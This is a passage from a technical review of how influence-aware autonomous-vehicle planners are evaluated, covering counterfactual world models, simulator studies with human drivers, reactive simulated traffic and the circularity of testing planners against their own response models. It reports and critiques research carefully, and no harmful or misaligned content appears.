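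Khanzada and colleagues say that the dataset does not establish exact causal effects. They could not restart the simulator from a saved complete state, so they replayed each route from the beginning and checked that the runs matched until the intervention. In the test set, 94.6 per cent of the pairs of runs matched closely enough, short of their target of 98 per cent. Some of the difference between paired runs may therefore come from traffic that already differed before the intervention. They also selected situations in which the expert went on to make a recognisable manoeuvre, which leaves out those where the expert missed the danger.

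Perfect replays would remove the first of these problems, but the branches would still come from CARLA, where software controls the other road users. A branch in which the ego vehicle accelerates shows how that software responds. If its simulated drivers always brake for a car that cuts in, cutting in will appear to work in all 606 situations. The later section on simulation discusses how realistic such drivers are.

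### What would have happened otherwise

Driving world models are neural networks that generate video of what a vehicle's camera will see next. Some of their developers say the models can show what would have happened if a recorded vehicle had acted differently. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, point out that this goes beyond conditional and interventional prediction. An interventional prediction covers every way a situation might develop after a given action, while a counterfactual prediction concerns one episode whose outcome is already known. If a car pulled out of a side street a second later in the recording, it should also pull out in the version where the ego vehicle brakes.

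Causal theory gives a three-step procedure. The first step, abduction, uses the recorded outcome to infer what must have been true at the time, for example that a car was waiting in the side street. The second replaces the ego vehicle's action, and the third predicts the result. World models normally receive only the earlier footage and the new action, so they omit the first step.

Zhang and colleagues built 186 test cases in CARLA, in which a vehicle emerges from a side street, cuts in or brakes ahead. They ran each scene with the original ego action, with a different action, and with the different action but without the event. The world model received 1.5 s of video and generated the next second. A score of 1 means the generated video looked like the run with the event, 0 means it looked like the run without the event, and 0.5 means it was equally close to both.

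Two published models, Vista and DrivingWorld, scored 0.38 and 0.31 overall. On the side-street cases, the clearest test, they scored 0.29 and 0.25, and the emerging car was usually missing. When Zhang and colleagues projected the later footage into the new camera position and let the models fill in the gaps, the overall scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67. But the measure is fairly coarse. When a simplified version of the method used footage of a similar event from a different episode, the scores were still 0.62 and 0.64, although the resulting images differed far more from the correct ones.

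The low scores are not a reason to reject a world model as a planner's response model. A planner has to decide before the car emerges, without the later footage, so it needs an interventional prediction that allows for both possibilities. Counterfactual prediction is useful after an incident, for example to find out whether earlier braking would have prevented a crash.

A more basic limitation for testing influence is that the benchmark's other vehicles follow fixed scripts and never react to the ego vehicle. Zhang and colleagues consider this justified because the horizon is short and drivers take about a second to respond. They note that over a longer period, the projected footage would show a pedestrian walking on even if that person would have stopped when the ego vehicle slowed. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model keeps other people's behaviour the same when the ego plan changes,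 whereas an influence-aware planner depends on how that behaviour would differ.

### Recordings that could support a causal claim

Zhang and colleagues also state that conditional and interventional predictions agree when the recorded ego action carries no information about the situation beyond the model's inputs. The 36 entries in front of waving drivers violate this condition, because the ego vehicle entered when those drivers had invited it to.

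Ma and colleagues suggest that claims about actions nobody took should state their causal assumptions and, where possible, draw support from controlled or natural experiments. Engineers can record a controlled experiment by having the vehicle choose at random between waiting at the junction and creeping forward at 2 m/s. Drivers who wave would then be equally common in both groups of encounters, so any systematic difference in how often drivers yield would be an effect of the creeping.

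A 2 m/s approach is suitable for a randomised trial on a public road because the ego vehicle can still stop after it has seen whether the driver brakes. The 5 m/s entry commits the vehicle before the driver has to reveal whether they will brake, so randomising it would mean accepting the crashes that the response model is supposed to predict. Engineers would have to extrapolate from the slow approach to the fast one, and that extrapolation would depend on the same response model they are trying to test.

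## Experiments with human drivers

Researchers can safely randomise the 5 m/s entry in a driving simulator, because nobody gets hurt if the participant responds late or not at all. They decide what the other car does, and a real person responds. The participant's intentions also don't affect which trial comes next, so a hidden wave can't mislead anyone about why the driver braked.

### Early studies

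The first tests with people were small. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) describes one test of the planner by Sadigh and colleagues. Eight participants, viewing the road from above, encountered the automated car during lane changes and at an intersection, while either attentive or distracted. The analysis relied mostly on visual inspection of averaged trajectories and systematically examined only whether the person yielded. In the related *Information Gathering Actions Over Human Internal State*, researchers distracted drivers with mobile phones to test whether the ego vehicle could detect the distraction. Its estimates were significantly better when it acted to provoke a reaction, for example by nudging into the driver's lane, than when it only observed.

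A later summary of this work, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, says the user studies suggest that such cars can change lanes and coordinate at intersections "safely and efficiently". A study of eight people can show that influence is possible, but it provides little evidence about safety. Even if all eight had yielded every time, up to 31 per cent of drivers in general might not (at 95 per cent confidence).

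Later experiments often gave each participant no more trials than earlier ones had. Scarì and colleagues found two lane-changing studies that reported only single trials. One of the most thorough studies in their review recorded the brain activity and opinions of 24 participants at intersections, but each person met the automated car only three times.

### A merging study with a human baseline

Scarì and colleagues propose judging influence-aware planners in four domains, with one measure for each: how the encounter makes the other driver feel (perceived safety), how that driver interprets the car's behaviour (a questionnaire), how much effort the encounter takes (time spent looking at the other car), and how well the car performs (the outcome of the merge).

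Twenty people took part in pairs, each person using a virtual-reality headset, a steering wheel and pedals. One car drove along a highway lane while another joined from a ramp. Cruise control set the speeds until the start of the merging lane, where the participants took over. After ten practice runs, each person drove 40 merges in random order, half against the other participant and half against the Sadigh planner, with equal numbers from the highway and the ramp. The researchers had given the planner a more realistic vehicle model and re-tuned its reward weights for that model. They told participants to expect only each other in the merges, but the automated cars were green or grey and the human-driven ones yellow or blue.

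Participants collided with the automated car 11 times and with each other three times. Scarì and colleagues report collision rates of 3 and 1 per cent, based on 200 trials per condition, and no statistically significant difference. But in their design, ten pairs each drove 20 merges against each other, giving 200 human–human merges, compared with 400 against the automated car. The rates are therefore 2.75 per cent with the automated car and 1.5 per cent between humans. Even if every merge is treated as independent, there were so few collisions that the planner's true rate could be anywhere from half to ten times the human rate.

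Scarì and colleagues excluded the collisions from the rest of their analysis because they wanted to describe typical encounters. That is reasonable for a study of driver experience, but an engineer assessing safety would want to start by finding out what the planner had predicted in each of those 11 merges.

The order of merging differed only slightly. Participants joining from the ramp merged in front less often when the highway car was automated (p = 0.024), but there was no significant difference when participants were on the highway. On these two traditional measures, the planner looks much like a human driver.

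Participants in both lanes spent significantly longer looking at the other car when it was automated, which Scarì and colleagues interpret as a higher workload. A driver who watches the automated car closely may notice it entering the lane sooner but miss a car braking ahead. The headset also showed no mirrors, so participants had to turn their heads to check on the other car. They used buttons on the steering wheel to report how safe they felt. At the moment the merging car crossed the lane marking, they reported feeling safe less often if the other car was automated, and Scarì and colleagues point to merges from the ramp in particular.

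In the questionnaire, 13 of the 20 drivers said that cars of different colours drove differently. One wrote that the green car "didn't know what he wanted to do", and others called the automated cars aggressive or reckless. The question mentioned colour, which may have prompted some of these answers. All 13 said they had changed their own driving. Five took the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead, and seven became more cautious. A response model fitted to the average of these drivers would mispredict how both groups respond.

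None of the four measures compares the planner's predictions with what the drivers did. The jerky driving that participants complained about might come from a poor response model, the new reward weights or something else in the adapted planner. The experiment randomised which kind of driver each participant met, but the automated car still chose its path based on what the participant was doing. The results therefore reflect the planner and the driver together and don't isolate how drivers respond to a given path.

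### When both drivers are waiting for each other

An influence-aware planner usually treats the other driver as someone who responds to it. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) argue in *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* that merging is reciprocal, with each driver signalling through speed and position while reading the other's signals.

The evidence comes from nine pairs of people in a simulator with a top-down view. Two roads met at a point, neither driver had priority, and in every condition the cars would collide if both kept their initial speed. Participants controlled only their acceleration. They tended to hold one acceleration for a while and then switch, so their intentions became visible in steps. Some drivers did very little. In one pair, for example, the left driver usually braked and the right driver hardly acted.

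Both habits make it harder for a planner to tell in time whether a driver will yield. A driver who is about to brake may look just like one who is used to others making room.

The pairs collided in 28 of 990 merges (2.8 per cent), although they had been instructed to avoid collisions. That rate is far higher than in real merging. The conditions forced a conflict every time, and a simulated crash harms no one, so such rates are useful for comparing conditions within an experiment but not for predicting crashes on the road.

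### Six levels of selfishness

How hard a planner should push is partly a design choice, and *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* varies it directly. The planner maximises a joint reward

$$R_J = \alpha R_E + (1-\alpha) R_H$$

where $\alpha$ is a selfishness factor. At 1, only the ego vehicle's reward counts, and at 0, only the human driver's.

The two cars started in adjacent lanes and had to swap before the road ended, after either 100 or 200 m. The researchers recruited 21 people and kept the 19 who had driving licences. Participants watched from above and drove with a keyboard, without knowing that software controlled the other car. Each drove 18 trials, drawn at random from the six levels of selfishness and two road lengths, and 325 trials were available for analysis. The table shows how often each car failed to reach its lane:

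| Selfishness $\alpha$ | Human driver failed | Ego vehicle failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2% | 52.2% |
| 0.2 | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| 0.4 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.6 | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| 0.8 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 6.7% |

Both cars failed least often at 0.6, and human drivers merged significantly sooner at that level than at 1. But with about 54 trials per level, the gap between 4.3 and 8.3 per cent is two or three failed merges. The completely unselfish planner did worst, and participants rated it the least considerate, because nothing in its reward favoured its own target lane and it wandered between lanes.

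More surprisingly, a fully selfish planner did no better for itself than a fair one. This is probably because $\alpha$ also changes the response model. The planner computes the actions for both cars that maximise a joint reward, and uses those computed for the human's car as its prediction. When $\alpha = 1$, it therefore predicts that the driver will help the ego vehicle reach its lane and ignore their own. The paper suggests that this false prediction made the planner keep revising its plan. The experiment can't separate the effect of selfish goals from the effect of a bad response model, but it shows that a planner may do worse when it overestimates how accommodating people are.

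Participants' safety ratings showed no clear trend, which the paper attributes to the top-down view. People in this kind of study can still notice a dangerous manoeuvre. In *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), participants said they felt unsafe when a robot car changed lanes very close to them.

### Meeting the same planner again

A response model with fixed parameters assumes that a driver will respond the same way in the hundredth encounter as in the first. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* reports two driving experiments that contradict this assumption.

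In the first experiment, 45 people took part online and ten drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals. Each participant encountered the same leader–follower planner 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The online participants watched an animation of each encounter and chose whether to yield or pass. The in-person drivers first practised on empty roads until they scored at expert level, so that improvements in their car control wouldn't be mistaken for adaptation to the planner.

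Between the first encounter and the last, online participants became significantly more likely to pass the automated car on the highway and at the intersection. At the roundabout, they had rarely yielded from the start. By the last encounter, the in-person drivers got significantly further along the road in all three settings, which means the planner was slowing them down less.

The planner's reward in this experiment was the negative of the human's speed, with a penalty for collisions. Participants scored points for making progress, so they had an incentive to look for a way past. A planner designed only to merge might keep its influence for longer, but 12 encounters in each setting is far fewer than a commuter would have with a local fleet in a year.

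If the planner notices that its influence on a human driver has faded, the ego vehicle is left waiting. It is more dangerous if the influence reverses, so that the driver speeds up instead of slowing down. Some drivers told Scarì and colleagues that they sped up to get ahead, which suggests that this happens. Suppose that the driver at the junction has learned to accelerate at 3 m/s² when a car enters. The human car now arrives after 1.9 s instead of 2.5 s, at almost 16 m/s, when the ego vehicle fills the whole conflict area.

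The second experiment compared three planners over 180 encounters for each of 20 drivers. The first was the same leader–follower planner, and the second added random noise to its actions. The third modelled how its own behaviour would gradually change the driver's responses, and planned for the effect on later encounters as well as the present one. Drivers learned to resist the influence of the first two, but the third was still slowing them on the highway and crossing ahead of them at the intersection after 30 encounters in each setting. It also had fewer collisions than the others at the intersection, though on the highway it had about as many as the noisy planner.

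Participants found this third planner harder to predict and felt they had to change their own driving more. The paper's explanation is that people can plan around a robot once they can anticipate it. In a further experiment, a drone switched at random between giving way early and giving way late, which kept 11 people unsure what it would do. This drone had to back away from them significantly less than a predictable one did.

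Making a car's intentions hard to read may preserve its influence over drivers, but it complicates safety assurance. Scarì and colleagues' participants felt less safe around a car whose intentions they couldn't read, and people who can't tell what the ego vehicle will do are probably harder to predict themselves. A planner might keep its average influence over drivers while its response model predicts each driver less reliably.

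Drivers can also adapt to automated vehicles by trusting them too much. Scarì and colleagues cite field and simulator studies in which people followed these vehicles more closely, accepted shorter gaps or felt more comfortable around them. Shorter following distances leave less room for error when the automated vehicle brakes.

### How people respond to a sudden conflict

If the driver doesn't expect the ego vehicle's entry, the encounter becomes an emergency. Schumann, Engström and colleagues at Delft University of Technology and Waymo modelled how people behave in such cases and compared the model with human data (*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, 2025).

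In a simulator study in Guelph, Canada, participants had a green light at a junction when a car from the right turned into their lane without yielding. Most people avoided the car when it pulled away from a standstill, but most collided with it when it approached at a constant speed, and about one in ten did so without any visible reaction. The comparison used 26 people in each version, so one in ten is about three people, and the true share could be from 2 to 30 per cent.

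In another simulator study, from Leeds, an oncoming car steered into the participant's lane along a fixed path at one of three angles, with 21 or 22 people tested at each. Most people escaped when the car crossed steeply in front of them or entered the lane only partly. At the middle angle most collided, although they had just as much time. The researchers' explanation is that drivers couldn't tell where the car would end up and so had no reliable escape route. An ego vehicle that hesitates halfway through an entry could create the same problem.

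Active inference is a neuroscience theory that people act to keep what they observe close to what they expect and prefer. The modelled driver imagines many possible paths for the other car and gives more weight to those that obey traffic rules. At each moment, the model measures how bad the driver's current plan looks and adds this to a running total. The driver makes a new plan only when the total reaches a threshold.

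In one simulation of a lead car braking, the modelled driver took 0.6 s to perceive the braking, another 0.6 s to reach the threshold and 0.2 s to move from one pedal to the other. The total of 1.4 s is longer than the one second allowed in the earlier example of a late response at the junction. With the longer delay, the human car in that example would hit the ego vehicle at nearly 8 m/s instead of 4.5 m/s.

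Schumann and colleagues set the model's parameters by hand using the car-following and oncoming-car scenarios, then applied it unchanged to the Guelph junction. It reproduced the pattern of collisions, and its median response times were generally within 0.2 s of the human ones. They also removed parts of the model one at a time. When they removed the expectation that others obey the rules, the modelled driver avoided nearly every collision with the car that never slowed. Human drivers probably respond late to such a car because they expect it to obey the rules. An influence-aware planner that enters without priority relies on other drivers responding quickly to behaviour they don't expect.

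The model differs from human drivers in ways that matter for this use. When the oncoming car entered the lane only partly, the modelled driver typically steered at least half a second later than people did. Its response times also varied less than theirs because every simulated driver had the same parameters, and the model doesn't represent distracted drivers. Matching the median response time isn't enough, since the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. The other car in the model never reacts, so the model can't yet simulate what happens when two drivers hesitate and then both go.

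### What the participants knew

Each of the 52 participants in Guelph drove through three emergencies, but Schumann and colleagues used only the first, because response times and collision rates changed once people began to anticipate a conflict. Each participant can therefore provide only one surprised response. The long experiments on adaptation need dozens of encounters with the same person, so their later trials are weak evidence of how an unprepared driver would respond.

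Participants differ from ordinary drivers even before the first conflict. They have volunteered, they know that someone is watching, and they usually have nothing to do but drive. In the merging study, most were students and researchers from one technical university, and the average age was 26. Attentiveness would make participants respond sooner than other drivers, while the lack of danger might make them more willing to race for a gap. These biases shift the measured yielding rate in different directions, so an engineer can't correct it by adding a simple margin.

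None of the planner experiments described here put a second human-driven car behind the participant, so they couldn't test one of the five ways to cause harm, in which a driver brakes for the ego vehicle and is hit from behind. Scarì and colleagues mention a lane-change study with three people driving in the adjacent lane, but its analysis mainly compared the planner's driving with that of humans doing the same manoeuvre. Gradual learning is untested at the relevant scale, because a few dozen encounters in a laboratory can't show the effects of months of sharing roads with a fleet.

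The experiments only partly cover drivers who respond late or not at all. The early study with distracted drivers was too small to estimate how often people fail to respond, and the delays measured in emergencies come from drivers reacting to scripted cars, not to a planner that might abort or adjust.

The remaining danger is that the planner picks a plan because its response model mispredicts how people will respond to it. This may well have happened whenever a planner chose its own manoeuvres against real people, but the published measures can't show whether it did. Researchers could repeat Chang and Ahmed's check on chosen plans in a simulator, where people respond to the plan under test, without recruiting extra participants.

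## Simulation in which other vehicles react

Experiments with people produce a few hundred encounters at a time, and each participant can give only one surprised response. Software drivers have neither limit. In *SPACER*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) trained simulated drivers that complete about 212 eight-second traffic scenes per second on one graphics processor, or 28 minutes of driving. At that rate, an engineer can run the 5 m/s entry a million times. The result then depends on which driver software the engineer chooses, because the software determines how the other vehicles respond.

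### Why log replay cannot test influence

The simplest way to simulate other drivers is log replay, in which every other road user moves exactly as recorded, whatever the ego vehicle does. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, offer log replay as one mode of nuPlan, a benchmark built on 1,282 hours of human driving in four cities. They warn that the simulation quickly diverges from reality if the planner does something the recorded driver didn't.

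Suppose that in one recording of the junction, the driver in the ego vehicle's place waited, and the approaching driver went through at 10 m/s. A planner that enters at 5 m/s during replay crashes every time, even if most real drivers would have braked. In another recording, the approaching driver waved and slowed. The replayed car slows at the same moment even if the ego vehicle stays still, so a planner that enters appears to have made the other driver slow. Because the replayed cars cannot react to the planner, neither result shows how it would influence a real driver.

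### Four kinds of reactive agent

A reactive agent is a simulated road user that responds to the ego vehicle. In nuPlan's reactive mode, each simulated car starts with the recorded position and speed of a real vehicle, keeps to the centre line of its lane, and accelerates or brakes according to the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Karnchanachari and colleagues say this avoids false collisions and lets scenes run longer. Pedestrians and cyclists still replay their recordings, because their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model. Neither of nuPlan's modes can therefore test a planner that edges towards a crossing to make a pedestrian wait.

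An IDM driver reacts only to the vehicle ahead. At the junction, the driver holds 10 m/s until the simulator treats the ego vehicle as the vehicle ahead, which may happen when the ego vehicle's bumper enters the conflict area at 1.2 s. The IDM car is then 13 m from the ego vehicle, which has no speed along the IDM car's lane. With common settings, the formula gives about 20 m/s² of braking, roughly twice what tyres can provide. The car needs less than 4 m/s² to stop in time, so it stops even if the simulator limits braking to a realistic level. Because IDM drivers react instantly and are never distracted, the entry succeeds in every run, whereas replaying the first recording always produces a crash.

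How a simulated vehicle reacts at a junction depends heavily on when the simulator classifies a crossing car as "ahead". *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows a junction where an IDM vehicle always takes the right of way, as if the ego vehicle weren't there.

Learned traffic models imitate recorded drivers. One of the best known, SMART, breaks recorded motion into a vocabulary of short movements and predicts the next movement for every vehicle in the scene, as a language model predicts the next word. The simulator carries out those movements, and SMART predicts again from the new situation. *Driving is a Game* (2025) tests a planner in traffic controlled by log replay, IDM or SMART, and says SMART is likely to be more human-like than IDM because SMART learned from human driving.

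Peng and colleagues use a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until plausible movements remain. In their simulator, only the vehicles that interact most with the ego vehicle react, judged by distance, relative speed and heading. The rest repeat their recorded movements. This keeps the traffic stable, but if the car following 8 m behind the braking car in the earlier example isn't selected, it repeats its recorded movement and hits the braking car. nuPlan's score wouldn't include this crash, because it counts only collisions that are the ego vehicle's fault.

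Self-play trains driving agents without recordings of human responses. One policy controls every car in the scene and learns by trial and error, usually through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), with rewards for reaching a goal and penalties for collisions and leaving the road. The agents learn to react to other cars because ignoring them leads to crashes, but the reward doesn't make them drive like people. In particular, the collision penalty gives an agent a reason to give way to any car that pushes in.

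SPACeR, the method of Chang and colleagues, ties self-play to a learned traffic model. If $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the learned model, each action $a$ in situation $s$ earns

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$$

and training also subtracts $\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which measures how far the agent's mix of actions departs from the learned model's. The second term did most of the work. Rewarding only the most probable actions made the agents less varied, and real drivers in the same situation do different things.

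The fourth kind of agent exists only in generated video. *BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, 2026) takes a single camera image and a path for the ego vehicle, and generates video of what the camera would see, along with a schematic view from above. It predicts the other vehicles' movements as part of the video. *ReactDrive* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first estimates where the other vehicles will go, then uses those estimates to guide the video.

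ReactDrive computes the other vehicles' movements from the entire ego path, so its simulated drivers can respond to a manoeuvre before it begins. Tang and colleagues found this kind of leak of future information in Trajectron++, and their test for it would be worth running on ReactDrive too. ReactDrive also predicts only one set of movements for each ego path, whereas some real drivers yield and others don't. BirdDreams can produce both outcomes. With the same starting image and ego path, one random seed led to a collision and another did not.

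### The same planners in different traffic

Peng and colleagues ran a set of planners through the same difficult scenes twice, first with IDM traffic and then with their learned traffic. nuPlan's score combines comfort, speed, progress and time to collision, and can fall to zero if the ego vehicle causes a collision, leaves the road or makes no progress. The last column gives the share of scenes in learned traffic where the score stayed above zero:

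| Ego vehicle controlled by | Score, IDM traffic | Score, learned traffic | No outright failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | 68.80 | 85.85 | 91.54% |
| IDM | 62.26 | 57.49 | 67.66% |
| PDM-Closed | 75.19 | 67.33 | 80.88% |
| PlanTF | 60.34 | 73.41 | 79.41% |
| Diffusion-Planner | 68.83 | 75.70 | 84.19% |

PDM-Closed is a hand-written planner that generates several IDM-style speed profiles, scores them and picks the best. PlanTF is a neural network that imitates human driving. PDM-Closed scores almost 15 points higher than PlanTF when IDM controls the other vehicles, but 6 points lower when a learned model controls them. Peng and colleagues suggest that rule-based planners benefit from the simplified behaviour of IDM agents.

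The reversal is less clear for safety than for the overall scores. Even in learned traffic, PDM-Closed avoided outright failure about as often as PlanTF, and nominally slightly more often. PlanTF leads because it passed every core measure in 67 per cent of scenes, compared with 47 per cent for PDM-Closed. The reversal is also confined to the difficult scenes. In randomly chosen scenes, PDM-Closed scored higher than every other planner in both kinds of traffic.

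In the table's first row, the ego vehicle repeats the recorded driver's path without reacting to other vehicles. Its score rises by 17 points when learned agents replace IDM agents. Perhaps the learned agents leave that path clear because they behave more like the original drivers. But all the vehicles outside the selected group replay the same recording as the ego vehicle, so they fit around its path. A planner that imitates human drivers, such as PlanTF, may also benefit from this.

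Hagedorn and colleagues (2025) also replaced IDM traffic with traffic controlled by a learned model, and tested many nuPlan planners in it. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their study as finding that IDM traffic overstates performance. Scores fell in the learned traffic, by different amounts for different planners, and the rankings changed. In nuPlan-R, by contrast, four of the five learned planners scored higher in learned traffic. Replacing IDM with a learned model can therefore raise or lower a planner's score, so it is evidently not a single, well-defined correction.

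Hajieghrary and colleagues, most of whom work at the Daimler Truck subsidiary TORC Robotics, argue that benchmark scoring explains part of these shifts. They tested their own planner on 150 recorded scenes with 25 rules. Two of the rules required the ego vehicle to stay within 2.4 m and 4 m, respectively, of the recorded driver's path. Replaying the recorded driver gets full marks on both, regardless of how well that driver drove. The planner scored 10.1 percentage points below the replay on these two rules, but on average only 0.04 points below it on the 16 rules about safety and traffic law. It did worse on some of those 16, including speed limits, where it was 2.3 points behind. They argue that more reactive traffic makes the recorded path harder to follow, so any rule tied to that path then penalizes good driving.

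The warning about scoring is sound, but Hajieghrary and colleagues did not test it as an explanation of the shifts, since they used only IDM agents. That explanation also fits nuPlan-R poorly, because the recorded path became much easier to follow there with learned traffic. And Karnchanachari and colleagues list no closed-loop measure of distance from the recorded path, though a planner's progress may be measured against the recorded driver's. Rules tied to the log probably matter more in benchmarks that score the path directly.

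### The circularity problem

None of the planners in the table chooses a plan for its predicted effect on others. For a planner that does, the simulated traffic must also serve as a check on the planner's response model, but that traffic is itself a response model. If the two models are the same, or were trained on the same recordings, the simulated drivers will yield where the planner expects them to.

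In the earlier example with the waving drivers, the response model predicted that 92.5 per cent of drivers would yield to a 5 m/s entry, when only 55 per cent would. A traffic model trained on the same recordings, which omit the waves, learns the same incorrect rate. About 92.5 per cent of simulated drivers therefore yield, and the planner's prediction looks accurate. Giving the traffic model a different architecture wouldn't help, because the error comes from the absence of the waves in the recordings.

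Using the same model in the planner and the simulation also hides errors that the planner's search has selected. In the earlier example with ten plans, the chosen plan's estimated risk averaged about 0.23 per cent when its true risk was 1 per cent. If the planner's model also controls the simulated traffic, the risk measured in simulation is about 0.23 per cent too. With a traffic model whose errors were unrelated to the planner's, the measured risk would average 1 per cent, because the search would not have selected for those errors. Shared errors therefore make a more thorough search look safer.

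Some influence-aware planners have been tested only on simulated drivers that follow the same model the planner assumes, which makes the test circular. Chari and colleagues, for example, tested their IDM-based controller only on IDM drivers. This checks the mathematics but gives no evidence that people drive as IDM predicts.

### Crossing planners with unrelated traffic

Engineers can break the circle by running the planner in several kinds of traffic, including some that share neither a model nor training data with it. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, did this for five planners and eight kinds of traffic. They took 1,000 scenes from Waymo's public recordings, selected for features such as crossing paths, dense traffic and short times to collision. The table shows the scores, out of 100, for six of the eight kinds:

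| Planner | IDM traffic | Self-play traffic | SMART traffic | Log replay | Aggressive traffic | Cautious traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 15.05 | 20.52 | 15.70 | 12.13 | 19.62 | 12.44 |
| PDM-Closed | 23.99 | 29.06 | 30.43 | 20.60 | 33.98 | 16.54 |
| SMART | 27.72 | 33.29 | 36.20 | 37.65 | 34.86 | 21.49 |
| Self-play | 46.69 | 59.53 | 48.50 | 38.81 | 58.44 | 44.34 |
| PDM-Closed with self-play | 48.49 | 59.37 | 54.09 | 41.66 | 63.97 | 47.60 |

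Every planner scores higher in self-play traffic than in IDM traffic, so the fact that the self-play planner gets its best score there isn't enough to show a home advantage. The size of the gain is better evidence. Changing from IDM to self-play traffic adds 12.8 points to the self-play planner's score, but only 5.1 to 5.6 points to the three planners with no self-play component. The hybrid in the last row, which uses the self-play planner when PDM-Closed has no acceptable plan, gains 10.9 points.

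The self-play planner caused almost no collisions at any stage of training when the other cars were also self-play agents. In IDM traffic, its collision rate was about ten times higher and did not steadily improve over 100 billion steps of training. An engineer who tested the planner only in self-play traffic would have concluded that it hardly ever causes a crash, and further training would have seemed to confirm this.

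Distelzweig and colleagues trained a single network to produce their aggressive and cautious drivers. During training, they gave each simulated driver its own random weights for ten parts of the reward, and the network learned to drive according to those weights. Fixing the weights after training produces a driver with a chosen style. They tested each style by having it control the ego vehicle in IDM traffic. The aggressive style collided most often, as intended, but the cautious style collided slightly more often than the normal one. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute this to hesitation in dense traffic.

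Cautious traffic was also harder for the planners than aggressive traffic. PDM-Closed scored 33.98 among aggressive drivers and 16.54 among cautious ones, who blocked its way while trying to yield. The planner can't change lanes, so it often failed to reach its goal, and a run scores zero if it misses the goal or ends in a crash. Engineers using such a comparison in a safety argument need separate collision counts, because a low score may only mean that the ego vehicle got stuck.

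The eight kinds of traffic do not provide eight independent checks. The aggressive, normal and cautious drivers share one network, so they may make the same mistakes, and another kind of traffic is a mix of the three. SMART was trained on Waymo's recordings, so for a planner whose response model was also trained on them, the unrelated traffic would be mainly the IDM and self-play agents. None of the five planners chooses plans for their predicted effect on others. The home advantage would probably be larger for a planner that did, because it would search for plans that its response model favours.

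Log replay cannot test influence, but it can test whether a planner stays safe when other drivers do not react. A replayed car follows its recorded path whatever the planner does, much like a driver who is looking at a phone. The self-play planner's collision rate was highest against this traffic. An influence-aware planner will look clumsy in log replay because no car yields to it, but it should still not cause a crash if it has kept a backup manoeuvre.

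Failures against the other agents are harder to interpret. IDM drivers brake without delay and self-play agents may do things that no person would, so a crash with one of them may reveal a fault in the planner or merely an absurd opponent. Someone has to examine the crash and judge whether a human driver could have behaved that way. (Engineers also build agents that deliberately cause crashes, but those serve to find rare failures and don't show how people usually respond.)

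### How engineers measure realism

The usual measure of a traffic model's realism comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. The model receives one second of a recorded scene and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times. The score depends on how probable the recorded behaviour is, given the distribution of behaviour across the 32 simulations. For example, if the recorded driver was travelling at 10 m/s after three seconds, a model does well on speed if many of its 32 simulated drivers were travelling at about 10 m/s at that moment. Acceleration, interaction with other vehicles, and position on the road are compared in a similar way, and the results are weighted and combined into a score between 0 and 1.

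On the interactive scenes of Distelzweig and colleagues, random movement scored 0.41, self-play agents 0.64, IDM agents 0.67, SMART 0.74 and the recorded drivers 0.80. The IDM agents scored much closer to the recorded drivers than to random movement, although they never leave their lane and have no reaction time. On Waymo's validation scenes, Chang and colleagues measured 0.71 for ordinary self-play, 0.74 for SPACeR and 0.77 for CAT-K, a learned model they also used as SPACeR's reference.

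Chang and colleagues found that the scores can be misleading. In one scene, the recorded driver turned into a parking lot, while the SPACeR agent drove straight on without leaving the road. This was a good choice, but the agent got a low score for its position on the road. Conversely, if sensor noise makes two recorded cars appear to collide, a model that reproduces the collision scores better than one that avoids it.

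For influence-aware planners, the larger problem is that the score averages over ordinary traffic. Suppose one recorded scene in 1,000 contains an entry as bold as the one the planner proposes. A traffic model that responds wrongly in every such scene loses at most 0.001, far less than the 0.03 that separates SPACeR from CAT-K. An engineer therefore learns almost nothing from the score about how a model will respond to the planner's boldest plans. If drivers in those few scenes had mostly waved the other car in, a model could even score perfectly on them and still be wrong about how drivers respond to a bold entry without a wave.

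Chang and colleagues tried to measure reactivity more directly by scoring 38 planners in log replay, in CAT-K traffic and in SPACeR traffic. The SPACeR scores correlated less with the log-replay scores than the CAT-K scores did. They interpret this as a sign that SPACeR agents react more, which may well be true, but agents that reacted in the wrong way would also lower the correlation. In addition, 18 of the 38 planners came from self-play, the method that also produced the SPACeR agents.

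### Responses that nobody recorded

Recordings don't show how other vehicles would have responded if the ego vehicle had taken a different path, so for both video worlds, people judged which responses looked more realistic.

Seo and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of videos with the same start and the same altered ego path, one from BirdDreams and one from a model that generates only the camera view. They told participants that a crash is realistic if the ego vehicle leaves no time to avoid it. In 375 judgements, participants preferred BirdDreams 57 per cent of the time and the other model 24 per cent, and called the rest ties. They could also say what was wrong with the video they rejected. Participants complained that vehicles failed to react appropriately in nearly half of the comparisons that BirdDreams lost and a third of those the other model lost. BirdDreams' main advantage was that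 its vehicles moved more plausibly, with fewer that slid, vanished or passed through objects.

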